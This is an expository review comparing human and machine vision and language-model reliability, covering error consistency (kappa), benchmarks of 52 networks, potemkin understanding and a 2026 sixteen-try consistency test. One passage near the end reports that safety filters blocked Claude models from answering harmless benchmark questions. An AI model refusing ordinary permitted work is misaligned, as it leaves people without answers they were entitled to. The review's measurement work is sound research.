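According to *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026), vision-language models favour shape more than the vision networks inside them do. The paper extends the method to seven kinds of conflict and tests whether instructions or worked examples can control each one.

The conflict can also be between an image and a piece of text. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) compared six vision-language models with an ideal observer, which gives more weight to the more reliable source. The models adjusted in the right direction, but by only 11 to 82 per cent of the ideal amount, and many of their answers copied the text.

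### What makes a comparison fair

A person or network may fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability the test is meant to measure. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) gives the example of babies, who drop their toys as if they did not know that things fall. But when researchers show them an object that seems to float, they stare at it longer than at one resting on a surface. They have some grasp of gravity (competence), but their poor control of their hands hides it (performance).

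Firestone recommends three ways to prevent such mistakes when comparing people with machines, one of which is to give the machine human limits. Researchers can alter a photograph of a cat so slightly that people notice nothing, but a network labels it a dog. But the network receives exact pixel values, while people look at a screen through imperfect eyes, and some of these alterations are too small for an ordinary screen to display. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the retina in front of several networks and looked for alterations that still fooled them. The altered cats also looked more like dogs to people, at least at a glance.

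Another way to compare people and networks is to restrict people to the labels a network can use. Networks confidently give labels such as "crossword puzzle" to some patterns that look meaningless to people. A person would describe such a pattern as bars and swirls, but the network can only use the labels on its list. When Zhou and Firestone had people choose from the same labels, people agreed with the networks more often than they would have by chance.

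This advice conflicts with the objection to restricted labels. Limiting both people and the network to 16 categories makes the comparison fairer, but the results are a less accurate description of how the network behaves in actual use. Equal options are necessary for studying whether networks see as people do, but someone deciding whether to install a network needs to know what it outputs with all its labels.

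The third recommendation is to fit the task to people and networks separately, even if that means showing them different images. Ullman and colleagues cropped photographs until most people could no longer recognise them, and found that people's accuracy dropped suddenly at a certain point. The "recognition gap" is the size of this drop between one crop and a slightly smaller one, so if 90 per cent of people recognise the first and 20 per cent recognise the second, the gap is 0.7. The average gap was 0.71 for people and 0.14 for computer models. They concluded that people use features that the models lack.

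But the earlier researchers had chosen the crops by testing people. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) let a network find its own smallest recognisable crops. Its recognition gap, the drop in recognition when a crop is made slightly smaller, was 0.99. The network was as sensitive as people to losing a little more of the image, but it needed different parts of the image.

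Firestone interprets the texture result in a similar way. Networks could learn to classify by shape, but their training had never required it. This suggests that to repair a network, it makes sense to change the data before the design. It is less reassuring for people who have to use the network as it is. If a classifier fails on noisy X-rays, knowing that different training would have prevented the failure doesn't help the patients.

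Showing people an image for 200 milliseconds allows a fair comparison with a network that has no feedback, but a radiologist can study an X-ray for minutes. The experiments therefore probably underestimate people's advantage on difficult images when they have time to look.

Firestone thought one difference between people and networks remained despite all these precautions. Nine CNNs had failed to learn to tell whether two shapes in a picture were the same or different, a task people find trivial. On one problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still near chance after a million. Funke and colleagues then trained ResNet-50, a larger network already trained on ImageNet, on 28,000 examples of each problem, and it reached high accuracy on all of them.

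With 1,000 training examples, the network still did worse on same-or-different problems than on problems about spatial arrangement. Funke and colleagues warn against treating even this gap as a difference between the network and people, because people already have a lifetime of visual experience when they take the test. Nobody knows how many examples a person without that experience would need.

Equal performance can also be misleading. In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) say that a good model of human vision should match people's overall accuracy and also their errors on individual images, a match measured by error consistency. Even a network with a very high score can be using a different method from people.

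Funke and colleagues tested ResNet-50 and people on drawings of a closed or open outline among other lines. The network classified 99.95 per cent of new drawings correctly, and people managed 88 per cent on a similar task. But the network's accuracy fell almost to chance when the researchers changed the colour or thickness of the lines, so its high score did not show that it had learned what "closed" means. People still scored 91 per cent when the lines were white instead of black.

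The researchers then trained a network that can use only evidence from patches of 33 by 33 pixels, too small to follow a whole outline. It still scored close to 90 per cent. The surrounding lines were all fairly long, so a short line with a loose end revealed an open outline. The researchers had not noticed this clue when they designed the drawings. ResNet-50 also did well on drawings in which the surrounding lines were short enough to hide the clue, so it must have used something else, which the researchers did not identify.

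## Measuring whether people and networks err on the same cases

A radiologist and a network that each misread 20 of 100 X-rays have the same accuracy, whether they misread the same 20 or entirely different ones. If they misread different X-rays, they are probably judging them in different ways. *Beyond accuracy: quantifying trial-by-trial behaviour of CNNs and humans* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) proposed error consistency, a measure that compares two decision makers' results image by image to detect such differences.

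### Agreement beyond chance

Error consistency takes into account only whether each decision maker got each image right. Suppose two viewers classify the same 100 images, with these results:

| | Second viewer right | Second viewer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First viewer right | 70 | 10 |
| First viewer wrong | 10 | 10 |

Each viewer is right on 80 images. They are both right or both wrong on 80 images too, so their observed agreement is 0.80. That looks high, but two viewers who are usually right will often agree by chance. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of the images and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent, which gives an expected agreement of 0.68. Error consistency, written κ (kappa), compares the agreement beyond chance with the most there could be:

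κ = (observed − expected)/(1 − expected) = (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

A κ of 1 means the viewers err on exactly the same images, 0 means they agree as often as expected by chance, and a negative value means they agree less often than that. The formula is Cohen's kappa, which researchers in medicine and the social sciences use to compare human raters.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, offer a more concrete way to read the number. Imagine that the second viewer copies the first viewer's result, right or wrong, on a share *c* of the images and answers the rest independently with the same accuracy. If *e* is the expected agreement, they agree on a share c + (1 − c)e of the images. Putting this into the formula gives

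κ = (c + (1 − c)e − e)/(1 − e) = c.

A κ of 0.375 is therefore what we would see if the second viewer had copied 37.5 per cent of the first viewer's results. The copying is hypothetical, but it lets us read the score as a proportion.

### Limits from unequal accuracy

Two viewers with very different accuracies cannot have a high κ. Suppose one is right on 95 per cent of images and the other on 60 per cent. Their errors overlap as much as possible if the weaker viewer also misses everything that the stronger one misses. They are then both right on 60 per cent and both wrong on 5 per cent, so the observed agreement is 0.65. The expected agreement is 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.59, and κ is 0.06/0.41, or about 0.15. In general, if p₁ is the higher accuracy and p₂ the lower, the largest possible value is

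κₘₐₓ = 2p₂(1 − p₁)/(p₁ + p₂ − 2p₁p₂).

If one viewer makes no errors, κ is 0 whatever the other does, and if neither makes any, it is undefined.

*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2025) gives a simpler limit, (1 − *d*)²/(1 + *d*²), which depends only on the difference *d* between the two accuracies. For a difference of 35 points, the limit is 0.38. Two viewers can reach it only if one's accuracy is as far above 50 per cent as the other's is below, so the true limit for a particular pair is often much lower.

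Unequal accuracy also changes the κ that a given amount of copying produces. The table shows κ for a network that copies people's results on 20 per cent of images.

| People's accuracy | Network right on 60% | Network right on 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.20 |

When people are right half of the time, κ equals the copying rate whatever the network's accuracy, so Klein and colleagues recommend images of that difficulty for comparing several networks with people. Their rule of thumb for experiments is a compromise of about 75 per cent human accuracy, partly because people need some success to stay motivated.

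### Networks resemble networks and people resemble people

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann applied the measure to people and sixteen standard CNNs that had classified the same images. On cue-conflict images, the average κ was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between people and ResNet-50. AlexNet, a much less accurate network from 2012, scored 0.080, so years of progress in accuracy had not made networks' errors on these images more like people's.

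The networks agreed with one another even more than people did. The highest κ, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, although they have different numbers of layers (121 and 18) and connect them differently.

Standard networks may have erred differently from people because they lack the brain's feedback connections. CORnet-S has such connections, and its designers had described it as the best current model of the brain areas that recognise objects. But this feedback had not made its errors more human, as its κ was only 0.066 with people but 0.711 with ResNet-50.

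A second network adds less safety when it errs on the same cases as the first. Suppose two networks are each right 80 per cent of the time. If their errors were independent, the second would be wrong on 20 per cent of the cases the first got wrong. With a κ of 0.79, it would be wrong on 83 per cent of them. A hospital that installed two such networks to check each other might therefore gain little.

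### The benchmark of 52 networks

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to 52 networks and 17 sets of unusual images, including sketches, silhouettes and noisy photographs. The benchmark contains 85,120 answers from 90 people. The table gives results for some of the networks, averaged over the 17 sets.

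| Network | Training images | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| BiT (101 layers) | 14 million | 67.2% | 0.252 |
| Large vision transformer | 1 million | 70.6% | 0.222 |
| ResNet-50 | 1 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |
| AlexNet | 1 million | 43.4% | 0.165 |

The best networks matched or exceeded people's accuracy on most of the image sets, although people again saw each image only briefly. People still agreed with each other clearly more than they agreed with any network. Noisy Student was far more accurate than people overall, yet its κ was close to AlexNet's.

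Larger training sets narrowed the gap between networks and people on five of the image sets: sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred photographs. More accurate networks also made errors more like people's on these five sets, but not on the other twelve, which included rotated, low-contrast and noisy photographs.

Part of the improvement on the five sets may come from how κ is calculated. People were more accurate than networks on these sets, so a more accurate network was also closer to human accuracy, which raises the highest κ possible. If people are right on 90 per cent of images and a network on 40 per cent, κ cannot exceed 0.14. If the network improves to 80 per cent, the limit rises to 0.62. When Qian and colleagues reanalysed the answers to edge drawings, they found κ was low wherever the difference in accuracy was large. They suggest this could explain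 why networks with more training data seemed more human.

Geirhos and colleagues also investigated why CLIP came closest to people. The amount of data cannot be the whole reason, since Noisy Student learned from almost as many images. Better labels did not explain it either, since a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet relabelled with CLIP's own answers did no better than an ordinary ResNet-50. A ResNet-50 trained with CLIP's method did poorly on the unusual images. CLIP's advantage seems to depend on the combination of its transformer design and its training with captions.

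Why networks agree with each other so much is easier to explain. The researchers suspected that networks trained on the same photographs learn the same shortcuts, whatever their design. If so, changing the photographs should alter a network's errors more than changing its design. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with two others:

| Compared with an ordinary ResNet-50 | Sketches | Edge drawings | Silhouettes | Cue conflict |
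|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, a different design trained on the same photographs | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |

The prediction held on all four sets, although the difference on silhouettes was small. This is evidence that the training data shape a network's errors more than its design does, but it does not identify the shortcuts.

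More recent studies have found similar gaps. *LAION-C* (2025) tested networks trained on huge collections of web images, and their κ with people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45. *A Rigorous Behavior Assessment of CNNs Using a Data-Domain Sampling Regime* (2025) found that networks reading values from charts were usually more accurate than people, but their errors were more like one another's than like people's. Researchers still use the 2021 benchmark. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), for example, applies it to 11 networks whose training ranges from purely classifying images to purely modelling them.

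### How certain the rankings are

A single image can change κ considerably. Suppose a person and a network each get 95 per cent of 160 images right, so each makes eight errors. If there are two images that both get wrong, κ is 0.21, and if there are three, it is 0.34.

Earlier studies often reported κ without estimating its uncertainty. Klein and colleagues estimated it by bootstrapping. This method draws images at random from the original set, allowing repeats, to make a new set of the same size, then calculates κ for that set. After thousands of repetitions, the range containing the middle 95 per cent of the results is the confidence interval. In simulations with a true κ of 0.5, the interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 images, roughly as large as the gap between people and networks in the 2021 benchmark.

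They then recalculated the whole benchmark in this way. Averaging over many image sets makes the final scores more stable than those from any single set. The main conclusion, that people agree with one another more than networks agree with them, still held. But every network's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking, so a further test is needed to tell whether the difference between BiT (0.252) and the vision transformer (0.222) is real. The broad order was fairly stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.88 between the original ranking and the resampled ones.

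Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by their similarity to the brain, uses error consistency as one of its measures. It does not store the networks' individual answers, so Klein and colleagues used their copying model to simulate plausible answers. CLIP came first, but any of the top ten networks could have been second.

For new experiments they recommend at least 1,000 trials per decision maker and an accuracy no higher than 90 per cent. The benchmark has only 160 edge drawings and 160 silhouettes. A hospital would find it especially hard to meet both conditions, because an accurate classifier makes few errors and each X-ray needs a diagnosis from a reliable source.

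### Noise in people's answers and bias in networks'

Unlike standard networks, people can answer differently when they see the same image twice. Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Decision-margin consistency*, showed 45 people the same edge drawings twice. The average κ between a person's first and second answers was 0.54, compared with 0.31 between different people. Much of the disagreement between people was therefore noise that also appears when one person repeats the test.

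To reduce this noise, Alvarez and Konkle compare how difficult each image is rather than whether one answer was right. They measure difficulty for people by the share of viewers who classified the image correctly, and for a network by the decision margin, the gap between its raw score for the correct label and its highest score for a wrong one. Decision-margin consistency is the correlation between two sets of these scores. To compare people with people, they split the participants into two groups and correct for each group's smaller size.

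On this measure, people agreed with one another more than networks did, which reverses the order in the 2020 study. Agreement between people and networks rose only slightly, so the gap between the two groups was, if anything, larger. The reason is clear from a rough calculation. When two viewers are equally accurate, κ equals the correlation between their results. The usual correction for noise divides a correlation by the square root of each viewer's self-agreement. This raises a κ of 0.31 between two people to 0.31/0.54, or 0.57, but raises a κ of 0.07 between a person and a noiseless network to only 0.07/√0.54, or 0.10.

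This method describes only an average person. To measure one image's difficulty to within 5 percentage points for an individual who is right 75 per cent of the time, researchers would need to show it to them 300 times, and the viewer would probably remember the image long before then.

Networks have a different problem, because they can look too similar to each other when they favour the same labels. If two networks label every image "bottle", they are both right on all the bottles and wrong on everything else, so their κ is 1 even though neither has recognised anything. Qian and colleagues found a milder form of this bias in the earlier data. After the usual conversion of narrow labels into 16 categories, many networks favoured the same few. When the researchers trained a new final step to choose among the categories, agreement between networks fell to more ordinary levels.

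An alternative measure, decision variable correlation, compares the internal activity behind decisions. For a pair of categories, such as cars and boats, it finds the direction in a network's activations that best separates the two. Each image's position along that direction shows how strongly the activations indicate one category over the other. The measure is the correlation between these positions across images for two networks, or for a network and a brain.

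Qian and colleagues used recordings of 100 neurons from each of two macaque monkeys that had viewed 3,200 images. The correlation was 0.57 between the monkeys and averaged 0.29 between the monkeys and 43 networks trained on ImageNet. More accurate networks were less like the monkeys, and networks trained on larger data sets averaged only 0.24. This contradicts the more hopeful reading of the 2021 benchmark, that more data made networks more like people. The studies differ too much to settle the matter, since one compares people's answers to distorted images and the other compares neural recordings from monkeys. But both found that networks differ from primates more than primates differ from each other.

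### Wrong labels and difficult images

Error consistency treats all wrong answers alike. If a person mistakes a blurred dog for a cat and a network mistakes it for a bottle, the two count as agreeing. Misclassification agreement applies the kappa formula to the labels they chose, using only the images that both got wrong. In the example at the start of this section, both viewers were wrong on ten images. Suppose they chose the same wrong label for six, and would have matched on one by chance. Their misclassification agreement is (0.6 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1), or about 0.56.

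Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, applied both measures to people and 31 networks, using data from the 2021 benchmark. The measures can give quite different results. With very low-contrast images, people agreed strongly on which images were hard but much less on what they mistook those images for.

The study also addresses a problem with averaging over distortions. A strong blur and a slight rotation have no common unit, so an average may mix images that people find easy with images that nobody can recognise. Xu and colleagues instead measure each distortion by its effect on people. They convert each accuracy *a* to ln(a/(1 − a)), which spreads out the values near 100 per cent, and calculate

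Δ = (average for distorted images − average for intact images)/(standard deviation for intact images).

If people average 90 per cent on intact images and 75 per cent on distorted ones, the converted values are 2.2 and 1.1. With a standard deviation of 0.3, Δ is about −3.7. Another distortion with the same Δ counts as equally difficult, even if it looks very different.

The images fell into four groups by score: intact or barely altered, moderately difficult, severely difficult, and so damaged that people were guessing. The researchers left out the last group because people do not agree with each other on those images, so a network could not be expected to agree with people either. They ranked the networks on the moderately and severely difficult images. Each network's score was its agreement with people divided by people's agreement with each other.

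On moderately difficult images, vision-language models and CNNs made errors more like people's than vision transformers did. On severely difficult ones, vision-language models and vision transformers were about equal, and both were closer to people than CNNs. (The paper's introduction reverses the order of CNNs and vision transformers, but its abstract and results both support the order given here.) A network's errors can therefore seem human on slightly blurred images and quite unlike people's on very blurred ones. At both levels, no network matched people's errors nearly as closely as people matched each other's.

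Xu and colleagues suggest that texture and shape still indicate the same answer in a mildly damaged image, so a CNN can agree with people while using different evidence. Severe damage removes the fine detail, and the CNN fails where people can still use the outline. This explanation would fit the earlier experiments on shape and texture, but the study did not test it directly. The study also did not separate the effect of a network's design from that of its training, because the vision-language models were trained on different data. The group of vision transformers also included EfficientNet, which is a convolutional network.

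### Training networks towards human judgements

If networks fail because they rely on different features from people, training them to judge images more as people do might make them more reliable. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) compared which parts of an image mattered to people and to 84 networks trained on ImageNet, and how each used those parts. More accurate networks were less like people, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that this pattern held in three data sets. But the 2022 paper also introduced a training routine, the neural harmonizer, that made networks both more accurate and more like people in their strategies. The trade-off therefore results from how developers usually train networks, and it can be avoided.

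Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, trained networks on a different kind of human judgement, in which people looked at three pictures and picked the odd one out. Someone shown a dog, a fish and a chair would probably pick the chair, because the other two are animals. Networks often recognise close similarities, such as those between breeds of dog, but miss these broader relationships. One standard network represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits that shared their texture, colour or background.

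Human judgements are expensive to collect, so the researchers used a small set of them to produce many more:

1. They adjusted a large vision model until its choices matched people's as closely as possible. This "teacher" agreed with people on 61.7 per cent of new triplets, when the most that disagreement between people allowed was about 66.7 per cent.
2. The teacher judged a very large number of triplets of ImageNet photographs, giving probabilities and not just a single choice.
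3. The researchers trained other networks to reproduce the teacher's judgements.

On triplets from broadly different categories, the networks then agreed with people between 66 and 69 per cent of the time, up from between 36 and 57 per cent. Two people agreed with each other 62 per cent of the time, but the comparison slightly favours the networks, because the researchers scored them against the majority's choice.

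The training also reduced failures on ordinary tasks. When networks learned new categories from one labelled example each, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. It also improved when the training and test images showed different subtypes of the same category, for example when a network learns "dog" from some breeds and is tested on others. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify, every network improved, by up to 9.5 percentage points.

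These are real gains in reliability, and some are on the kind of distribution shift that causes problems in use. But the main results of Muttenthaler and colleagues concern accuracy and similarity judgements rather than error consistency, so they show that the networks made fewer errors, but not whether the remaining errors were more like people's. A network that groups lizards with other animals could still diagnose pneumonia from the letter on an X-ray, since nothing in the training concerned X-rays.

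Human judgements are also not always worth copying. Pierson and colleagues' network found painful knee damage that radiologists' grades missed, and training it to judge X-rays as radiologists do could have removed that advantage.

### What shared errors cannot show

Two decision makers can have a κ of 1 and still use different methods. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, which sort a list in different ways but always produce the same result. Similar errors are therefore necessary but not sufficient for a shared method.

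Two systems that use the same method may still err on different cases. A person who takes the same test twice presumably uses much the same method both times, yet the κ between the two attempts was only 0.54. A low κ is good evidence of different methods only after researchers have allowed for noise, unequal accuracy and bias towards particular answers.

Whether a hospital should want a network that makes the same errors as people depends on how it will use the network. Xu and colleagues argue that such errors are easier to predict and more acceptable, because they reflect the limits of human perception rather than a hidden quirk. That argument is reasonable where users have to anticipate when the system will fail, but a missed pneumonia harms the patient just as much if a radiologist would have missed it too.

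Human errors are a disadvantage if a person is supposed to catch the network's mistakes. Suppose a radiologist and a network are each right on 80 per cent of difficult X-rays, and the radiologist reads each one without seeing the network's answer. The copying model then gives the following results:

| κ between radiologist and network | Network's errors that the radiologist repeats | X-rays that both get wrong, per 1,000 |
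|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 26% | 51 |
| 0.33 | 46% | 93 |
| 0.79 | 83% | 166 |

At a κ of 0.07, the radiologist would disagree with the network on most of its errors, and a second look at those cases could correct them. At 0.79, the radiologist would agree with the network on most of its errors, so nobody would notice them. A developer who made the network's errors more like people's without making them rarer would make the radiologist's check less effective. The same problem arises when one language model checks another, and researchers have proposed a variant of error consistency to measure it.

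## Comparing people with language and multimodal models

The makers of an image classifier can test it on the one job it does. A language model answers questions about law, cooking and calculus, and nobody can test it on everything people will ask. People therefore try it on a few questions and guess how it will do on others. This works fairly well with another person, since someone who can solve a differential equation can almost certainly add two numbers. But a language model that can solve the equation may still get the addition wrong.

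### Guessing from a few answers

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked survey participants to estimate the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly. Participants then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey covered 79 tasks and produced 18,972 such examples.

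For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change people's estimates for the other. When estimates did change, they followed patterns that the researchers could predict with BERT, an older and much smaller language model. BERT predicted a change more often after a wrong answer (46 per cent) than after a right one (32 per cent).

A more capable model can do worse in practice if it leads users to guess wrongly about what else it can do. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that can both do any arithmetic. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Suppose a user has 100 questions of each of these three kinds. The user sees that the first model can only do arithmetic, gives it those 100 questions and gets 100 right answers. The second model solves a multivariable problem, so the user trusts it with all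 300 questions, and it gets the 100 single-variable ones wrong.

To look for this effect in real models, the researchers compared the answers of eight models with people's likely expectations, as estimated by BERT. Let *b* be the expected chance that a model answers a question correctly. The model scores *b* if it is right and α(1 − *b*) if it is wrong, and the researchers divide its total score by the highest possible total. A larger α gives more weight to foreseeing errors.

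With α = 1, OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score of the eight models, 0.569. With α = 99, which suits someone who would use a model only when at least 99 per cent sure of it, GPT-4 had the lowest, 0.379. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence when errors have serious consequences. But the best score at that setting, from a far weaker model, was only 0.392. When α is 99, nearly all of the score depends on the wrong answers, so these figures imply that people would have given every model a roughly 60 per cent chance of being right on the questions it got wrong. They are therefore stronger evidence that people failed to foresee errors than that GPT-4's errors were the hardest to foresee.

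People might still be safe if they used models only for easy tasks. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested this with 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. The tasks included addition, anagrams and questions about geography and science. They rated each question's difficulty by the percentage of people expected to fail it.

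The models did worse as the questions got harder, as a user would expect, but almost all of them also made errors on the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. Someone who has seen a model add 50-digit numbers has little reason to check its answer to 3,913 + 92, but the model could still get that kind of sum wrong. Early models often avoided questions they could not answer, while later ones more often gave plausible wrong answers. People who checked the answers to difficult questions often overlooked the errors.

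Asking a model which tasks are difficult may not help much. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated the difficulty of tasks from a graduate economics exam. Their ratings identified the very hardest tasks but otherwise had little connection with whether the models succeeded. Adding an irrelevant detail to a task lowered the chance of a correct answer by about 13 percentage points on average, and by about 21 points on tasks that a model normally solved at least half the time.

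### Exams designed for people

Developers often report how language models do on exams written for people, such as school and medical tests. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why a short exam can test a person's understanding but may fail to test a model's. An exam asks only a few of the possible questions about a subject, but people misunderstand subjects in a limited number of ways, and examiners choose questions that expose those misunderstandings. A model may misunderstand the subject in ways that people don't, which the exam can miss.

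A haiku has lines of five, seven and five syllables. Suppose the only mistake people ever make about haikus is to think that the middle line has eight. Then one question about the length of that line is enough to test a person, because anyone who answers "seven" understands haikus. But a language model might answer "seven" and still accept poems with lines of any length as haikus.

More formally, an interpretation *f* of a concept labels each possible use of it as valid (1) or invalid (0), and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. Let F be the set of interpretations that people can have. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions for which any *f* in F that agrees with *f*\* on those questions must equal *f*\*. But a model with an interpretation outside F could answer every keystone question correctly and still misunderstand the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding,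 after the fake villages of Russian legend.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models' definitions were correct 94.2 per cent of the time, but the models often failed to use the concepts they had defined correctly. They failed 40 per cent of the time both when writing an example that met certain conditions and when editing one. When judging whether something was an example, they were wrong about 27 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

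People can also recite a definition they can't apply, so a definition may be too easy a test. The researchers therefore required several correct judgements as well, but models that passed this longer test did only modestly better on further questions. The researchers did not measure how often people who could define a concept would fail the same tasks, and relied instead on examples of mistakes they thought nobody who understood the concept would make.

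The models date from early 2025 or before, so the failure rates are probably out of date, but the argument about exams does not depend on them. As on any held-out test, a high score still predicts success on more questions of the same kind. But before concluding that a model can do the work the exam qualifies a person for, someone has to check that it does not fail in ways that people never would.

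### Sixteen tries at a simple task

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested whether current models can do simple things every time. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The researchers, who work at Google and Google DeepMind, built the test as follows:

1. They wrote prompts that each require one simple skill, and kept a prompt only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries.
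2. They wrote four variants of each prompt, changing details such as names or layout but not the reasoning required. They kept only variants that at least one of seven models failed. This gave 315 families of five prompts.
3. Four people answered each original prompt without a calculator, a search engine or any other software aid. The researchers dropped 64 families because fewer than three of the four people were right.
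4. They dropped another 115 families after checking for ambiguous questions and wrong answers, then removed one variant from each of the rest.

The final test has 136 families of four prompts. Eighteen models answered each of the 544 prompts six times.

Success on one try is the share of all these answers that were correct. The stricter measure is the chance that a model succeeds on all 16 tries in a family, four at each prompt. If a model got *c* of its six answers to a prompt right, the chance that four answers drawn at random from the six are all right is

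C(c, 4)/C(6, 4),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. With five right answers, this is 5/15, or one third. The researchers multiply the results for the four prompts, so a single wrong answer in 24 cuts the family's score from 1 to one third.

The table shows six of the models. The last column is the one-try score raised to the sixteenth power, which is what the 16-try score would be if errors were independent.

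| Model | One try | All 16 tries | All 16, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 97.3% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

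GPT-6.2 Astra did much better than 70 per cent because its failures were concentrated on a few prompts. In four tries at a prompt, it succeeded at least once 97.9 per cent of the time and every time 97.5 per cent of the time. It therefore failed on nearly every try at about 11 of the 544 prompts, spread over about ten families. Checking the model by running a prompt again and comparing the answers would reveal almost none of these errors. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was far less consistent, succeeding at least once in four tries 83.6 per cent of the time and on all four 52.6 per cent of the time.

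Kelly and colleagues argue that the models' failures rarely come from a lack of ability, since every model solved nearly every family at least once in 16 tries. But a family counts as solved if the model succeeds on any of its four prompts. When GPT-6.2 Astra failed one prompt, it could usually solve the others in the family but almost never solved that one, so in practice it could not do that version of the task.

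When one of the top 12 models made errors in a family of four prompts, it usually failed on only one prompt and answered the other three correctly every time. This makes failures hard to predict from examples, because a user who had tried those three prompts would have good reason to expect success on the fourth.

Safety filters sometimes blocked the Claude models from answering these harmless questions, and the researchers also counted each refusal as a failure in the strict score. Without the refusals, Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4 per cent.

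Other tests of consistency give similar results. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) measured how often models succeeded on all ten prompts in a related set. On instructions about the number of words to write, GPT-5 followed 96 per cent of single prompts and succeeded on all ten in 88 per cent of sets. Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, managed 83 and 40 per cent. If errors had been independent, the models would have succeeded on all ten in 66 and 16 per cent of sets, so their failures were clustered too. *Beyond accuracy: evaluating the reliability of large language models for medical assessment* found that some models made no errors when they completed the task but failed entirely on at least one of three runs, so a hospital could easily have chosen one of them after a single test.

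### Different tasks are hard for people and for models

In Humanity's First Exam, 90.8 per cent of people's answers to the original prompts of the final 136 families were right, and 12 of the 18 models did better on one try. The researchers had selected prompts in people's favour by removing those that people often failed and keeping those that models had failed. Nobody asked people to answer 16 times, so it is unknown whether they would be more consistent than the best models.

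People and models did differ in which kinds of prompt were hard for them. On prompts about mathematics and following procedures, people were right 76 per cent of the time and models 98 per cent. On prompts about pictures, the figures were 84 and 83 per cent. Kelly and colleagues also compared human and model accuracy across 19 narrower categories, and found a Spearman's rank correlation of −0.64. This measure is 1 when two rankings are the same and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Logical deduction was the hardest category for people, but the models almost always got it right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest categories for people and among the hardest for models.

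The human figures come from all 315 original prompts and the model figures from the 136 that remained, so only the order of the categories can be compared. The five models used to select the first prompts were tested on all 315 and showed the same order across the broad categories, so the difference between the two sets probably did not cause the reversal.

The researchers' choice of prompts is harder to rule out as a cause of the correlation. Current models rarely fail at simple arithmetic or at editing text, so a prompt that makes one fail may have to be tedious, and people with only pen and paper make mistakes on tedious tasks. When asked to list the capital letters in a sentence, for example, three of four people left out a letter or added one. An ordinary photograph, by contrast, may be enough to make a model miscount. The correlation therefore describes prompts that models had failed,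 and it might be weaker for everyday questions.

The reversal is compatible with the finding by Zhou and colleagues that models do worse on questions people consider harder. Zhou and colleagues compared questions within one kind of task, such as short and long additions, while Kelly and colleagues compared different kinds of task. A person could be right that long additions are riskier than short ones but still be wrong to think that any addition is riskier than counting mugs.

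An AI model that classified the models' wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam attributed about 73 per cent of them to misperceiving a picture, and a second AI model gave nearly the same figure. Longer reasoning did little to prevent such errors. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at high effort instead of low, its 16-try score rose from 55 to 98 per cent on mathematics and procedures, but only from 67 to 70 per cent on pictures.

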